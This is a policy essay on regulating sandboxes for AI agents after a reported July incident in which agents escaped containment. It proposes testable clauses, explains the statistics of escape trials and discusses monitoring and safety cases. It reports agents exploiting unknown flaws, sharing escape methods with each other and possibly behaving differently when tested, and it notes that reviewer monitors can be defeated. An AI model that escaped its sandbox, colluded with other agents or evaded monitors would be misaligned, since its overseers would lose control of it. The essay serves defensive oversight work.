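NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, tells organizations to block network traffic by default and allow it only by exception. An assessor can test this, and the baselines for moderate- and high-impact federal systems include it. However, NIST wrote the control for networks in general, and it does not say which exceptions an agent should have.

NIST also intends to cover agents in its planned overlays for AI, which are at an early stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents. That request may lead to guidance, but it doesn't bind anyone. CISA can set binding deadlines for civilian agencies, but its June 2026 directive deals with known software flaws, and the agents in the OpenAI incident used unknown ones.

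The developers' own rules are more specific. An assessor could check OpenAI's two layers of network controls or time its 30-minute response. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has sections on sandboxing during testing and internal use. But a company can change these practices, and SB 53 binds a large developer only to its current published framework.

None of this guidance sets a deadline for AI developers to have a particular sandbox control in place. SB 53 might not have brought the July incident to officials' attention either, since it requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The pending FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours even without harm.

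### Clauses an assessor could test

Suppose Congress added sandboxing to the draft law for model weights, which would take effect on 1 July 2027. The clauses below would apply to testing and internal research. On customers' machines, the first three would govern the product's default settings.

| Deadline | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Report every confirmed escape within 72 hours, harmful or not | Compare the reports with a sample of security alerts |
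| 1 January 2028 | No network access by default, including indirect access through other services | Try to reach the assessor's own server, directly and through each permitted service |
| 1 January 2028 | Separate credentials for each task, which expire when it ends | Try to use one afterwards, or from another task |
| 1 July 2028 | Complete logs that the agent cannot change | Run a scripted session and look for missing or altered entries |
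| 1 July 2028 | Ability to stop every session of a chosen model within 30 minutes | A timed, unannounced drill |
| 1 July 2028 | Independent testing before a new model first uses tools, and after any major change to the sandbox | Attempts to escape by assessors whom the regulator chooses |

Incident reporting comes first because it requires no new equipment. Companies already have the methods needed for the next two clauses, though applying them to thousands of research tasks would take work. OpenAI removed a shared credential from new research workloads within days of the July outage, so at least some changes can be quick.

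A simple ban on internet access would not have stopped the July incident, because the sandbox already had no direct connection. The wording about indirect access is stronger, but an assessor might still have missed a flaw nobody knew about. The reporting clause could have helped more. If staff had confirmed the unauthorized internet access they saw in late May, a regulator would have heard about it about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. This is a judgment in hindsight, and a regulator might also have underestimated the warning.

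The rule should let developers fix a sandbox immediately and test it afterwards. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with FIPS 140, where repairing a certified product can invalidate its certificate.

### What 300 successful trials prove

A sandbox can pass independent testing and still have a high failure rate. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, an assessor who ran 300 independent trials would still have a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, chance of seeing no agent escape.

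The assessor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. At a 1 percent failure rate, a million sessions would produce 10,000 failures.

| Trials without a failure | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million sessions at that rate |
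|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits. But a sandbox that fails once in 1,000 sessions would pass a 300-trial test about 74 percent of the time. More trials are feasible if software can run them. At ten minutes each, 3 million trials would take 1,000 machines about three weeks.

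The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and similar to later use. Repeating one attack 300 times against the same software is closer to one trial than to 300. The choice of tasks matters too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its cybersecurity test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. A trial with only solvable tasks might have revealed no problem.

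The bound also fails when an attacker or agent adapts. Suppose one unusual sequence of actions defeats the sandbox and occurs in one in a million ordinary sessions. An attacker who discovers the sequence can repeat it, so the sandbox will fail against that attacker close to 100 percent of the time. Agents can also raise the failure rate by sharing what they find, as they did in July, when one agent's success made later successes more likely.

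A new model may find escape routes that its predecessor could not, so the old trials are a poor guide. It may also recognize a test and behave differently, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment. A regulator should therefore treat 300 clean trials as evidence about one model, one configuration and the attacks that the assessor tried. A single escape is more informative because it proves that a route exists.

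### How sandboxing could become theater

A company could have its sandbox certified and then change the settings. OpenAI's rules were stricter for some workloads than for others even before the incident, and an assessor who tested only the strictest version would learn little about the rest. The regulator could instead require every sandbox to run a small test program that tries forbidden actions each day and reports any that succeed. The program would reveal a change of settings within a day, but only if the change allowed an action the program was written to try.

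Failures of human approval can be harder to notice. Suppose an agent asks its user for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user would see about one dangerous request every five working days. Most people would soon stop reading the requests. The logs would still record a human decision for every action, which would satisfy an assessor who only counted approvals. A better test would insert harmless requests that the user ought to refuse and measure how many the user approves.

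Fewer permission requests would also help. OpenAI offers customers of its coding agent an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permission and either blocks risky ones or refers them to the user. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, this mode flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the reviewing model can make mistakes, and the same hidden instructions might work on both models.

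Exceptions could also undermine the rule. A company that grants internet access to 9,000 of its 10,000 research workloads can truthfully say that its default is no access. OpenAI's new policy lets research workloads use a controlled internet service case by case, which may be reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell how often OpenAI grants this access. Each exception should have a named owner, a reason and an expiry date, and the company should report the total to the regulator. If the total is high, testing the default would not be enough, although the number alone would not prove that the exceptions were careless.

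### The gap between public evidence and actual monitoring

Monitoring is the second line of defense when a sandbox fails, and outsiders know little about how well it works. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developer intended.

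Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

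A reader of the public report would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring, even if every statement in the report was true. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and did not test Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review, but it did neither.

Redactions were a bigger obstacle in a later METR project. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

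Direct testing gives firmer evidence. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities when it tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot exercise. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also investigated the July incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). All this work depended on the companies' cooperation. A mandate could require companies to give evaluators access, and could let evaluators report to the regulator what they could not publish.

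### A fixed rule or a safety case

A law could require a safety case instead of setting fixed clauses. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator or outside reviewer would judge the safety case at each release.

Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published reviews by its own staff and by METR. METR (2026) later reviewed the original and revised versions of a report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. The August 2026 report sets out eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment. A reviewer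 can reject one claim and work out how much of the overall argument still holds.

A safety case suits sandboxing in some ways. A company can use one to treat a test and a research assistant differently, and to explain why an exception is acceptable for a particular model. The company also has to reconsider the case when the model improves, whereas it can go on passing a fixed test that has become too easy. Someone who had to argue that OpenAI's sandbox would hold against a model skilled at finding unknown flaws might have asked what would happen if the supporting service failed.

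It is hard to judge whether the argument is good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra took part in METR's investigation of the July incident but wrote in a personal capacity. If reviewers cannot agree on what would disprove a claim, a developer can answer each objection with more text, and the review could drag on as FedRAMP's review of GCC High did.

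Fixed clauses are easier to enforce because a regulator can test whether an expired credential still works, and penalize the company if it does, without first proving how likely a catastrophe is. Fixed clauses are also harder to waive quietly under pressure to release a product. But a company could pass every test in the table and still give an agent far more access than its task requires.

Fixed clauses could set the minimum for every sandbox, and the developer would have to use a safety case to justify any exceptions and explain what would contain the agent if one layer failed. For each important claim, the developer should state in advance what test result would prove it wrong, so that reviewers can judge the safety case by more than how well it is written.

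The timing of the review matters as much as its form. The model behind most of the July incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review at each release would have missed it. Anthropic's August report covers some unreleased models and describes a review before internal use. Even so, thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a section of that report about "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Developers should review a model before it first gets tools inside the company, and again whenever it gains a significant new kind of access.
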